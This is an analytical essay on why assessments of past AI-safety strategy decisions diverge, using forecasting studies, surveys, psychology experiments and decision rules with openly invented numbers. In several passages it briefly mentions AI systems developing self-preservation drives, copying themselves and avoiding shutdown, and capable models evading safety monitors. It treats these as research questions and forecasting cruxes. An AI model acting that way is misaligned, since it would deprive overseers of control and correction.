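People disagree about whether technology follows underlying trends or whether single acts redirect it. Christiano and Oliver Habryka disagreed about this in the case of ChatGPT, and Christiano said Habryka's way of assigning causes was implausible for other technologies too. That suggests a general view of history, which a person could hold before forming any opinion about AI. Bensinger is usually sceptical that individuals made the race worse, because somebody else might have taken their place. He makes a partial exception for effective altruists, since few other people had their combination of traits and views.

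People with opposite views of the danger can also agree that warnings about it helped start the AI race. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay that mocks people who warn about superintelligence, says they inspired the founding of OpenAI and other labs by spreading the belief that superintelligence was achievable and supremely powerful. Alexander, who thinks the danger is real, made a similar charge against MIRI in his reply to Bensinger.

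Trust in particular leaders affects how much a grader expects from a promise or a board seat. Turner lost that trust over a contract that had little to do with alignment difficulty. Sceptics can also point to OpenAI's safety framework. Rodriguez notes that the company amended it in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar ones. Two graders with the same p(doom) could disagree about whether this clause is candour about competition or advance notice that the promise will fail.

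Political forecasts matter most when people share a first choice but disagree about the fallback. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander describes a scenario by Kokotajlo's team in which America and China regulate AI jointly. In it, Americans make only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally and sometimes tries to thwart them. Alexander supports the plan but wants to protect the fallback because he doubts a pause will come. A grader who thought a pause likely would have less reason to protect it, even with the same view of alignment.

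People also disagree about strategy because they have different views of computer security. Christiano argues for pausing now partly because he fears that China could steal a powerful model. After a theft, a lab that wanted to slow down would face a rival with the same system. Someone equally pessimistic about alignment who trusted the labs' security could more easily wait to see whether a pause was needed.

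### Moral rules

Vitalik Buterin objected to racing because everyone who thinks they are responsible could claim the same right to race. Alexander answered him with analogies. He supports Democrats as the lesser evil, would not ask Ukraine to surrender just because war is evil, and would not ask a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, replies with cases in which the lesser evil creates the same danger as the greater one. In one, drug cartels arm themselves to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first and restore democracy later. Pace asks whether a government that has stopped the cartels should then reward the citizens or arrest them. This is a poor test of Alexander's fallback, because the fallback is meant for a world where nobody has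 managed to stop the rival. In Pace's last analogy, a safety company starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's. This is a fairer test because the competitor is still at work.

None of these analogies includes a probability, and neither does a rule against helping to build something that might kill everyone. The normal-technology grader thinks the danger is too small for the rule to apply.

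Such a rule still needs a boundary. Alexander compared working at a frontier lab with paying to use its models, which implies that millions of customers are complicit. Mowshowitz was appalled by the comparison and thinks a customer's small economic contribution is nothing like developing the technology. But he accepts that harms and benefits can sometimes override a moral rule, and the size of the risk matters again for anyone who agrees.

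### How much alignment difficulty explains

In an online exchange about AI strategy, one commenter claimed that people's models of the alignment problem explain about 90% of the variance in strategy. Christiano doubted this held in most groups. He saw a huge amount of disagreement even among people with the same view of alignment difficulty. He thought more of the variance came from beliefs about what different groups might agree to, how conflicts unfold, and what happens inside an organisation that is only nominally committed to safety.

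Neither of them offered data, but the earlier calculation comparing a safety job with campaigning for a pause shows how both could be right. Each row below assumes four equally common types of grader, one for each combination of the two values shown for each belief. All the values are invented.

| Chance that the fallback works | Effect of the campaign (points) | Variance explained by the first belief | Variance explained by the second |
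|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or 90% | 0.3 or 0.5 | 90% | 6% |
| 5% or 90% | 0.1 or 1 | 44% | 31% |
| 50% or 70% | 0.1 or 1 | 5% | 88% |

The remainder comes from the interaction between the two beliefs, since a successful campaign is worth more to someone who expects the fallback to fail. Every row uses the same formula, and only the spread of opinion differs. Alignment difficulty might therefore explain 90% of the variance in one group of people but not in another.

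The commenter's figure is plausible for a debate between MIRI and people who expect current methods to work. Christiano's answer fits arguments among people who share much of their outlook. Whole communities probably fall between the two. The safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave a wide range of p(doom)s, which suggests that even specialists' estimates spread well beyond the narrow range in the last row.

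The 90% figure also depends on what counts as a model of alignment. The commenter included whether a company's leaders are security-minded enough for their AI to be alignable at all, which Christiano might have counted as a question about institutions. The chance that the fallback works is ambiguous in the same way, because it depends on the labs' competence as well as the science. Counting trust in leaders separately would lower the share attributed to alignment.

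Turner, Casper and Dai are evidence for Christiano's side, since alignment difficulty doesn't explain their positions. But they were picked because they are exceptions, so they can't show how common such people are.

### Where the risk model nearly settles the matter

Among these cases, the risk model comes closest to settling the verdict on research into human feedback. None of Christiano and Habryka's estimates of how much ChatGPT sped up AI would change the mind of a grader who thinks alignment is hard, or of one who thinks it is tractable and regards the research as a first step. The regrading after the break-in is similar, because the break-in changed beliefs about alignment but not the earlier decisions. The risk model also nearly settles whether a ban would be a good law if it passed.

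For the 2017 grant and the choice between a weak bill and a strong one, the risk model nearly determines the verdict only for a grader who thinks alignment is tractable. A grader who thinks alignment is hard also needs to know how the grant affected the pace of AI and what legislators will do after a weak bill passes.

In the remaining cases, the risk model is only one of the factors behind the verdict. The size of p(doom) cancels out of the calculation about voluntary policies, so the verdict depends on beliefs about companies and legislators, and to some extent on whether the promised safeguards can be built. In judging a safety job, a change in how much campaigning achieves can matter more than a large disagreement about alignment. Both graders approve of Anthropic's training delay, and much of the criticism of it came from people who suspected a marketing motive or feared rules that would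 shut out smaller competitors. People can have either concern without any view on how hard alignment is.

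## Studies of how experts' theories shape their judgments of the past

Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have become without Open Philanthropy's grant, so anyone who judges the grant has to imagine it. In the 1990s the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how experts on world politics answer such questions. He found that their general theories helped predict which alternative histories they believed.

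### Almost wrong and almost right

In the first of two studies published in 1998, Tetlock measured how committed each expert was to certain theories of history. According to one theory, neorealist balancing, states unite against any state that threatens to become too powerful. If this is a firm law, Hitler was bound to fail. Tetlock then presented claims that history had nearly gone another way, for example that Germany would have won the Battle of Britain if Göring had kept up his attacks on British airbases and radar stations. The experts judged whether Göring could have kept up the attacks, whether doing so would have won the battle, and whether a German victory would have changed world history.

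Experts who held a theory were more likely than others to reject the close calls that threatened it. They seldom denied that the first event could have happened, and more often argued that other forces would soon have brought history back to its actual course. Christiano makes the same kind of argument when he claims that others would have developed training on human feedback anyway.

Such scepticism can be reasonable, since an expert may believe in balancing because the supposed close calls look implausible. Tetlock therefore also measured the experts' *need for closure*, a liking for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity. Experts who scored high on closure and simplicity most often rejected close calls that threatened their theories. Personality seems to affect these judgments, though we can't tell from this result which experts were right about Göring.

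In the second study, which dealt with failed forecasts, experts readily accepted that events had nearly gone the other way. Those who had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years tended to say that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had almost succeeded. Some who had expected white minority rule to last in South Africa said it would have, without two exceptional leaders, de Klerk and Mandela.

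Tetlock found that experts commonly defended their failed forecasts in five ways. They said that the conditions for the forecast had never been met, that an outside shock had intervened, that the predicted event had nearly happened, that it would still happen later, or that politics is too unpredictable for the failure to mean much. Several of these defences have appeared in disputes about AI. Hubinger said that the case for responsible scaling policies had depended on governments making them law, and a defender of the OpenAI board seat said that Altman might well have stayed out.

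Any of these defences may be correct. Hubinger, for instance, had stated his condition in 2023, before anyone knew whether governments would meet it. But Tetlock also found that the experts who had been most confident used such defences most. Those who relied on them heavily stayed confident after being wrong, while others who had been wrong became less confident.

In 1999 Tetlock reported a similar double standard for new evidence. He asked experts to imagine that researchers in the Kremlin's archives had found documents showing whether Soviet history could have gone differently. They were more critical of the research when its findings contradicted their views. This is better evidence of bias than the reactions to Göring, because the quality of the imaginary research did not depend on what it found. Even so, a rational person can demand more proof of a surprising result than of an expected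 one.

### Imagining the alternatives in detail

Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow tested in 2001 whether thinking more carefully about alternatives would make experts less certain. They asked experts on the Cuban missile crisis to estimate, for each day of the crisis, how likely it was to end peacefully or violently. Experts who first considered particular ways the crisis could have ended differently judged that a violent ending had remained possible for longer. The same happened when experts invented the alternatives themselves and divided them into more and more specific possibilities.

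Experts with a low need for closure changed their estimates most, but their estimates also became less coherent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert gives a violent ending a 20% chance and a peaceful one 80%. When asked about four separate ways the violence could have begun, the expert gives 10% to an American air strike, 8% to a clash at sea, 7% to an accidental launch and 6% to an invasion. These add up to 31%, and adding the peaceful ending makes 111%. Each story sounds plausible when told in detail, and the expert forgets to lower the probability of the others. People with a high need for closure made this mistake less.

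A grader can make the same error when estimating *d*, the months of preparation lost because of a decision. Someone who first puts the loss at half a month might then list four ways the decision sped up AI, such as new investment and new competitors, and give each a quarter of a month. The estimate doubles to a full month, although the grader has learned nothing new. For a hard-alignment grader, who counts each lost month as half a percentage point of harm, the harm rises from 0.25 to 0.5 points. A defender of the decision can underestimate the loss in a similar way, by listing all the other people who might have done the same thing.

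### Judging a decision by its outcome

The outcome of a decision may also influence how experts judge it. In five studies published in 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave undergraduates descriptions of decisions others had made under uncertainty. In one, a doctor decided to operate on a man with a heart condition, knowing that the operation carried a small risk of death. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, but they still rated the decision-maker's thinking as better when the outcome was good. Those who were asked whether outcomes should affect their ratings generally thought they should not.

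In 2023, Aiyer and colleagues published a preregistered replication of the first experiment. They found the effect again in a much larger online sample, even among participants who said that outcomes should not count. A critic who promises to judge a past safety decision only by what people knew at the time may therefore fail to do so.

Outcome bias can lead two graders who know the same outcome to different verdicts only if they disagree about whether that outcome was good. Given ChatGPT's success, a grader who sees a useful product would think the research behind it was wise, while one who sees the start of a race would think it was reckless.

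In their experiments on gambles, Baron and Hershey also told students how the rejected option had turned out. The students rated a choice more highly when the alternative had done badly. People who judge AI strategy never learn how the rejected option would have turned out, so they have to guess from their own beliefs. Someone who is sure that a less careful company would have taken Anthropic's place in effect assumes that not founding Anthropic would have turned out badly. The experiments suggest that this assumption could improve that person's opinion of the founders' reasoning as well as of the result.

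### Two views of AI among 111 experts

Field's survey was about AI, unlike the studies described so far. Field emailed it to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses. Participants rated their familiarity with technical ideas and with ideas from AI safety. They then rated their agreement with nine statements, read one of four short passages, and rated the statements again.

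The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, and that others overstated catastrophic risks. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The split resembles the one between the normal-technology grader and the other two.

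In a question close to a verdict on strategy, Field asked when people should build AI that does science better than the best human scientists. Average agreement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI was 3.4 out of 5 among those who answered "soon" and 1.8 among those who answered "never". Beliefs about control were therefore correlated with preferences about pace, as the calculations in the earlier cases would predict.

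Most participants agreed that the danger matters, but they did not share a common priority. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. People who knew more about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation, were less likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. This correlation could also arise because people who already consider the subject silly don't read about it.

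The reading passages were a weak test of Field's explanation. They ranged from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's account of alignment to a news article that did not mention existential risk. Respondents' answers shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to show that any passage had an effect. Only 87 people reached that part of the survey, and a few minutes of reading may be too little to change anyone's view. Still, if ignorance of the arguments were the main cause of scepticism, stating them clearly should have changed more minds.

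### What public arguments disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied arguments instead of survey answers. They used three language models to analyse the first 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast and break guests' statements about AI into conclusions and premises. The models classified each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a belief about causes, a definition or a value. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

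The researchers compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found that 82% had incompatible conclusions. They then looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if every other point were settled.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements on existential risk | Share expected if people disagreed equally about every type |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
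| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree that extinction would be unacceptable, but disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

Most of these root disagreements are about the parts of a risk model, which supports the idea that graders with different risk models will disagree about strategy even if they care about the same things. But podcast guests have reasons to present their views as predictions rather than preferences. Koçak and colleagues recovered many premises that speakers left unstated, including more than two-fifths of the value premises, but they warn that public arguments need not match private reasons. The arguments they studied were also about what AI will do, whereas a verdict on the 2017 grant could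 depend on a moral rule that never comes up in a debate about extinction.

### What 17 specialists called mistakes

McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, asked directly about the field's record. Between March 2023 and February 2024 he interviewed 17 people who worked on AI safety, and his last question was whether the field had made any big mistakes. The answers varied widely:

| Mistake | People who raised it |
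|---|---|
| Relying too much on abstract theoretical arguments | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with the public | 6 |
| Contributing to the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind | 5 |
| Thinking too little for themselves | 4 |
| Being too close to those companies | 3 |
| Calling for a pause in AI development | 3 |
| Neglecting the public and government | 3 |

The numbers count only people who brought up a theme, so the other twelve did not necessarily approve of the three companies.

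Some experts' verdicts followed closely from their models of AI risk. Alex Turner opposed proposals for a pause because he considered the technical theories behind them baseless. Ben Cottier wanted to buy time because he was not optimistic about finding good alignment methods. Nora Belrose gave an AI takeover only about a 1% chance and worried more about extreme inequality. She favoured open-source AI, which would spread control of the technology, and thought a pause would make alignment research worse.

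Other verdicts depended on politics or history. Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI's existence might be good overall because ChatGPT had made policymakers pay attention. Hubinger defended MIRI's early theoretical work as the best choice available at the time, because researchers had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on, though he thought experiments had since become more useful.

McLean chose interviewees partly for the diversity of their opinions and did not intend them to represent the field, so the interviews show that specialists can disagree about the field's mistakes but not how common each verdict is. Nobody from MIRI was available, although several interviewees criticised it, so the interviews also leave out many of the people most like the hard-alignment grader.

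### Months of argument between sceptics and the concerned

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Tetlock, ran a tournament on threats to humanity to test whether people with opposing risk models would persuade each other, or at least learn what divides them, if they spent enough time together. According to Hadshar, 80 of the 169 forecasters were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 89 were experts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, particularly about AI in the long run. Neither group changed the other's views much, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments.

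The institute then organised an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the 22 participants, who belonged to two groups. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

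Participants looked for *cruxes*, questions due to be answered by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. They forecast the risk twice for each crux, once assuming the answer was yes and once assuming it was no. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the code and data behind the study, contains these conditional forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that neither group moved substantially towards the other. One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap between the groups.

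An invented example shows why resolving even a good crux narrows the gap between the two groups so little. Suppose the concerned group gives a yes answer a 50% chance, and would put the risk at 25% after a yes and 15% after a no. The sceptics give a yes a 30% chance, and would put the risk at 0.3% after a yes and 0.04% after a no. These numbers are consistent with the groups' current estimates of 20% and 0.12%. A no would narrow the gap to about 15 points, but a yes would widen it to almost 25, because the concerned group would raise their estimate by far more points than the sceptics would. If the real chance of a yes is 40%, halfway between the groups' forecasts, the expected gap is 18.9 points, one point less than now.

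The narrowing comes entirely from the groups' different forecasts for the crux. If both groups thought a yes equally likely, the expected gap would not change, because each group's beliefs after a yes and after a no, weighted by the chance of each answer, must average to its current belief. People who agree about the next few years but disagree about the rest of the century therefore can't expect near-term events to bring them together. The institute largely reached this diagnosis, finding that longer-term expectations and more general differences in outlook explained more of the dispute than forecasts up to 2030 did.

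Rosenberg (2025) reports in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, the later journal article on the research, that the two groups' estimates differed less over longer periods. When asked about very bad outcomes from AI over many centuries, including outcomes short of extinction, both groups gave figures of 30–40%. Many sceptics therefore saw AI as dangerous but expected any disaster to come later, which would make a month of preparation now worth much less. They could call a decision that sped up AI by a month harmless even if they feared the same eventual outcome as its critics.

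The lack of movement is not unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations in other fields. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Many understood the problem in more detail afterward but kept their original theory.

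The tournament and the collaboration show that differences in risk estimates can persist through months of careful argument, though neither had participants judge a past decision. Disagreements about past decisions will probably persist too when they depend on those estimates. Argument might still change verdicts that depend on something else, such as how much a board seat achieved.

### Which way the influence runs

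People may reach a verdict first and then adopt a risk model that supports it, which reverses the order of the calculations in the earlier cases. Someone who has taken a job at a frontier lab has a motive to believe that alignment is tractable, because otherwise the job looks useless or harmful, while years of campaigning against the labs give a person a motive to believe it is hard.

In Field's results, beliefs about AI risk varied strongly with people's jobs. On a five-point scale, safety researchers gave an average of 1.57 to the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The gap between safety researchers and industry is half the length of the scale. The safety researchers' average is uncertain, however, because most of them came from a single fellowship programme and there were probably few of them.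 Every average for the group is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven people answered.

Even a reliable gap could have several causes. People who are already worried may choose safety work, or the work may increase their worry by surrounding them with worried colleagues. Employers may also hire applicants who share their views. The adversarial collaboration has the same problem, because expertise and concern coincided almost completely in its two groups.

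Psychologists have faced this difficulty in studying whether choices change preferences. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked people to rate household products, let them choose one of two to keep, and asked them to rate the products again. They now liked the chosen one more and the rejected one less. But Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that this pattern could appear even if nobody's preferences had changed, because the first rating measures a preference imprecisely and the choice reveals more about it. Later experiments that corrected for this still found an effect, though a smaller one. Deciding to join a lab may likewise both reveal a person's existing optimism and increase it.

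Three of McLean's interviewees complained that the field was too close to the leading companies. They worried that researchers at those companies might have an incentive to want their own company to succeed first, and that contracts limited what these researchers could say. Holly Elmore suspected that technical people had persuaded themselves that the work they enjoyed was the best way to save the world. If she is right, enjoying research could raise someone's estimate of how much it helps, even without a salary at stake.

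Hubinger's case shows how hard it is to separate these causes. He told McLean that the AI company Conjecture had done outreach badly, partly because it attacked sensible proposals such as responsible scaling policies. He had helped draft Anthropic's policy, which gave him a stake in the verdict, but he presumably worked on it because he thought it was a good idea. His public agreement with Coxon in 2026 is also evidence against explaining his views by self-interest alone. Carlsmith held his bleak view of the risk before he joined Anthropic, and Coxon became more opposed to the race while working in it.

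A small shift in belief can reverse a verdict. Suppose a decision would cut the risk by one point if alignment is tractable, but adds 0.25 points either way through lost time. A researcher who puts *a*, the chance that the work addresses the real problem, at 0.2 should call the decision a slight mistake. If the researcher goes along with it anyway and a year among friendly colleagues raises *a* to 0.3, the researcher should then call it a slight success. An outsider who sees only the final value would conclude that the verdict came from the researcher's risk model, and would miss that the decision had helped to shape that model.

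To find out which influence is stronger, researchers would have to change one belief and measure whether the other changes. They could give people the same account of a decision such as the 2017 grant, vary the evidence each person sees about how hard alignment is, and compare their verdicts. They could also randomly assign people to defend or attack the grant and measure whether their estimates of alignment difficulty move. None of the studies of AI experts did either. An easier method would be to record people's risk estimates before they apply to a frontier lab and again a year later, including people the lab turned down.

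## Ways to grade a decision without relying on one risk model

People's estimates of AI risk seldom converge, even after months of argument. To agree on a verdict, graders therefore need a standard they can all apply despite their different estimates. The available methods reduce the influence of beliefs about AI to different degrees, and each makes some assumptions of its own.

### Grading the decision-maker

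One method is to grade how well people reasoned from the beliefs they held at the time. In 2017 Open Philanthropy argued that short timelines made influence over OpenAI more valuable, but it did not consider that they also made lost time more harmful. A grader can spot this omission without any view on how hard alignment is. Carlsmith's case for joining Anthropic does better on this test because he weighed the company's contribution to the race and the influence of salary and colleagues.

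The grader still has to decide which gaps matter. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly would find Open Philanthropy's silence about speed harmless, while someone who thinks alignment is hard would consider it the most serious flaw in the case. Good reasoning can also start from bad premises. To judge whether a premise was reasonable in 2017, graders have to weigh the evidence available that year, and the beliefs that divide them now may affect how they weigh it.

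Holding people to their own stated criteria leaves graders less freedom. Open Philanthropy published its review questions with its grant to OpenAI, so anyone can ask whether the partnership concretely changed what the company did. But this method favours people who set themselves easy goals. Anthropic, for instance, chooses the safety goals in its Roadmap and grades its own progress. To compare two decisions, a grader must judge whether each set of criteria was demanding enough, and that depends on how great the danger is.

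Promises and candour are easier to check. Graders can agree, whatever their p(doom), that Anthropic dropped its commitment not to train dangerous models without adequate safeguards, that it announced the change before its models reached the higher thresholds, and that it redacted the most important evidence in METR's study of the company's research speed. Honesty has value under almost any risk model, because governments and rivals who rely on false information will make worse decisions.

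Graders still disagree about what a promise covered, as with Anthropic's early reluctance to push the frontier, and about how much a breach should count. If keeping a promise to pause would give a careless company the lead, a grader who expects that company to cause a disaster may want the promise broken, but one who thinks both companies are equally dangerous will not.

Graders can also look at intermediate results that are good under nearly every risk model. Almost anyone would want OpenAI's monitoring to catch the next break-in sooner than it caught the one at Hugging Face. The tractable-alignment grader would value this improvement highly because it gives developers time to fix faults, while the hard-alignment grader would value it less because they expect more capable models to evade the monitors. Graders disagree about whether some other results are good or bad. When a frontier lab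 doubles its safety team, one grader sees more protection and another sees more talented people helping a company to race.

### Moral rules

Vitalik Buterin's test, which is to consider what would happen if everyone did the same, still depends on a risk model, though a much rougher one than the formula V = a·s − d·m requires. To apply the test to the AI race, a grader has to imagine everyone racing. If AI will for now be no bigger a change than the industrial revolution or the internet, competition between many developers might spread the benefits widely, and racing could pass the test. If AI able to destroy the world may be less than three years away, which Buterin describes as the other common view, a race that everyone joins would be a disaster.

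A flat prohibition, such as a rule against helping to build anything that might kill everyone, depends on even fewer assumptions. It doesn't require estimating whether safety research will succeed or how many months would be lost because of a decision. It does need a probability below which "might" no longer applies, because without one it could forbid much of ordinary biology.

### Choosing under several risk models at once

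A grader can also use several risk models and ask which option does acceptably under all of them. The table compares working with a frontier lab, abstaining, and doing safety work outside the labs. In the first example of a verdict, working with a lab cuts the risk by one percentage point if alignment is tractable and doesn't cut it if alignment is hard. It also loses half a month, and each month is worth 0.1 points in the tractable case and 0.5 in the hard one. The table uses these invented figures, and those for outside work are invented too.

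| Option | Alignment is tractable | Alignment is hard | Worst payoff | Largest regret, without outside work | Largest regret, all three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engage with a lab | +0.95 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Do safety work outside the labs | +0.60 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.35 |

Two decision rules that don't use probabilities give opposite verdicts on whether to engage or abstain. *Maximin* picks the option with the best worst-case payoff. It picks abstaining, whose worst payoff is zero, over engaging, whose worst payoff is −0.25. *Minimax regret* picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between an option's payoff and the best payoff available under the same risk model. It picks engaging, because abstaining has a regret of 0.95 if alignment is tractable, while engaging has a regret of at most 0.25.

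Outside work *dominates* abstaining: it is never worse and is sometimes better. A grader can therefore reject abstaining without knowing how hard alignment is. With outside work added as an option, maximin has a tie at zero between it and abstaining, and dominance breaks the tie in favour of outside work. Minimax regret still selects engaging, whose largest regret is 0.25, compared with 0.35 for outside work, so the two rules still lead to different choices.

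Every payoff also depends on someone's beliefs. If engagement requires three weeks of preparation instead of half a month, its largest regret rises to about 0.35, the largest regret for outside work falls to about 0.33, and minimax regret switches to outside work. A disagreement over a few days of preparation can therefore decide the verdict, as it could for a single grader who assumes alignment is hard.

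The choice of risk models matters as much as the payoffs. Stephen Casper fears that better alignment could make misuse more harmful, and neither column covers that possibility. Suppose a third column for his view gives −0.40 for engaging, zero for abstaining and −0.10 for outside work. Outside work no longer dominates abstaining, and maximin returns to abstaining. Minimax regret switches to outside work, because its largest regret is still 0.35 while engaging's has risen to 0.40. Judging Casper's view plausible enough to include therefore changes both verdicts, even though no one has assigned it a probability.

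### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research organisation RAND developed a computer-based method of this kind, called robust decision making, which tests strategies against a very large number of plausible futures rather than seeking predictions. They designed it for *deep uncertainty*, RAND's term for situations in which the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, how actions, consequences and probabilities are related. Lempert (2019) argues in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that seeking predictions can be counterproductive and even dangerous in a fast-changing world.

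Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, explain it through a study of climate policy that David Robalino and Lempert published in 2000:

1. Robalino and Lempert built a simulated economy whose members choose how much energy to use. They compared a carbon tax, subsidies for new technology, and both together.
2. They set a plausible range for each uncertain quantity and used a search algorithm to choose 1,611 combinations that would represent the possible futures.
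3. They identified the five quantities that mattered most and measured each policy's regret as those quantities varied.
4. They looked for the conditions under which each policy did well. The combined policy could beat the tax alone if energy users had different preferences and if the technology either became cheaper at scale or taught its users something.

Analysts then search the whole range of possible futures for ones in which the favoured policy fails. If they find any, they can design a better policy and start again.

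Lempert defines a robust strategy as one with small regret over a wide range of plausible futures. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that saying a strategy does well in *more* futures than its rivals seems to require some way of measuring how many futures there are. That measure behaves like a probability, which the method was supposed to avoid relying on. The way a grader divides up the futures can also change the result, even if nothing about AI changes. On the scale of alignment difficulty, engaging beats abstaining in one of two futures if the grader counts only "tractable" and "hard", but in five of eight if the grader counts each of levels 2 to 6 and 8 to 10 separately.

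Their other objection is that an option's regret depends on which other options are available. Suppose we add campaigning for a pause to the original table, with a payoff of +0.50 if alignment is hard and zero if it is tractable. Campaigning has a largest regret of 0.95, so minimax regret doesn't choose it. But the best payoff in the hard case is now 0.50, which raises the largest regret of engaging to 0.75 and that of outside work to 0.50. Adding campaigning therefore changes the rule's choice from engaging to outside work.

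Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a fixed standard instead, especially for catastrophes, which are terrible even when nobody could have done better. For example, a grader might accept any option that never raises the risk by more than 0.1 points, though someone must still choose that threshold. Outside work passes this test in the original table, whatever else is available. Mogensen and Thorstad also note that nobody can yet judge robust decision making by its record, because it is a recent method for policies that take decades to play out.

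### Robust strategies for AI

RAND applies the method mainly to water, energy and coastal planning. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) hopes that this and related methods can repair broken conversations between experts, decision-makers and the public. People concerned about AI have made many forecasts, but *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* reports no known use of this kind of computer modelling in AI governance.

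Some policy researchers have compared a few scenarios instead. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) uses four hypothetical futures to argue that countries should invest in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from AI accidents. A country that adopts AI later but handles accidents better could end up ahead of the one that developed it first. All four futures assume large benefits from AI and differ only in the type and scale of the harm.

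Jackson places the four futures between radical abundance and cataclysm, so they do not test resilience against human extinction, the outcome hard-alignment graders fear most. He also sets aside most questions about who gains and who loses, which are central for the normal-technology grader. The argument for resilience may be correct, but it is robust only across the futures and goals he included.

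CFG's *AI preparedness* recommends twenty policies for Europe that perform well in all five of its scenarios, which include market consolidation, an arms race between America and China, and international cooperation. CFG used the same scenarios to find the policies and to test them, so a future outside the five could expose a weakness in any of the twenty. The choice of goals also limits the proposal, because CFG wanted policies that strengthen Europe's strategic position, which can conflict with lowering the risk for everyone.

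*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States aim to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, rather than try to win the race or restrict the pace of progress. A grader who thinks alignment is hard and a slowdown is the only effective remedy would say the strategy leaves out the most important option.

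Some researchers try to make policies easier to change. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that policymakers be able to act early and scale up quickly, that rules respond to changing conditions, and that risk thresholds suit complex systems. The FRONTIER Act does poorly on responsiveness because officials can't lower its size thresholds. This criticism holds under many risk models. But an adaptive policy needs a signal to respond to, and graders who expect no warning before a catastrophe will doubt that the signal would come in time.

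### Policies that rival views both support

Asterisk's 2025 article *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is the clearest agreement between people with opposed risk models. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with Daniel Kokotajlo and two of his *AI 2027* co-authors. Nicholas Carlini, who brought them together, produced the first draft. The project began at a workshop where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

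They agree that nobody has solved alignment, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They also agree that companies should disclose their safety measures and accept independent audits, that governments should build enough expertise to follow the industry, and that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous.

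A grader can apply these standards to some of the cases without choosing between the two views. OpenAI failed the shared standard of caution because it left its monitoring software off during the July 2026 tests. SB 53 does well because it requires disclosure and protects whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act's audit requirements also do well when judged separately from its override of state laws.

The statement does not help grade the 2017 grant, safety jobs at frontier labs, Anthropic's training delay or a ban on superintelligence. It also leaves open whether control can work without alignment once AI surpasses people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safeguards other than alignment to help manage AI's effects, while *AI 2027* expects those safeguards to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view of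 safeguards and five of their other claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible.

Narayanan and Kapoor have warned against relying on compromise. In a passage that a reader quotes in the comments at Astral Codex Ten, they say transparency helps under either view, but other measures reduce risk under one view and increase it under the other. Limiting powerful AI to a few actors might contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate the market. Open-source AI would make society more resilient to ordinary misuse while possibly releasing a superintelligence that nobody can control.

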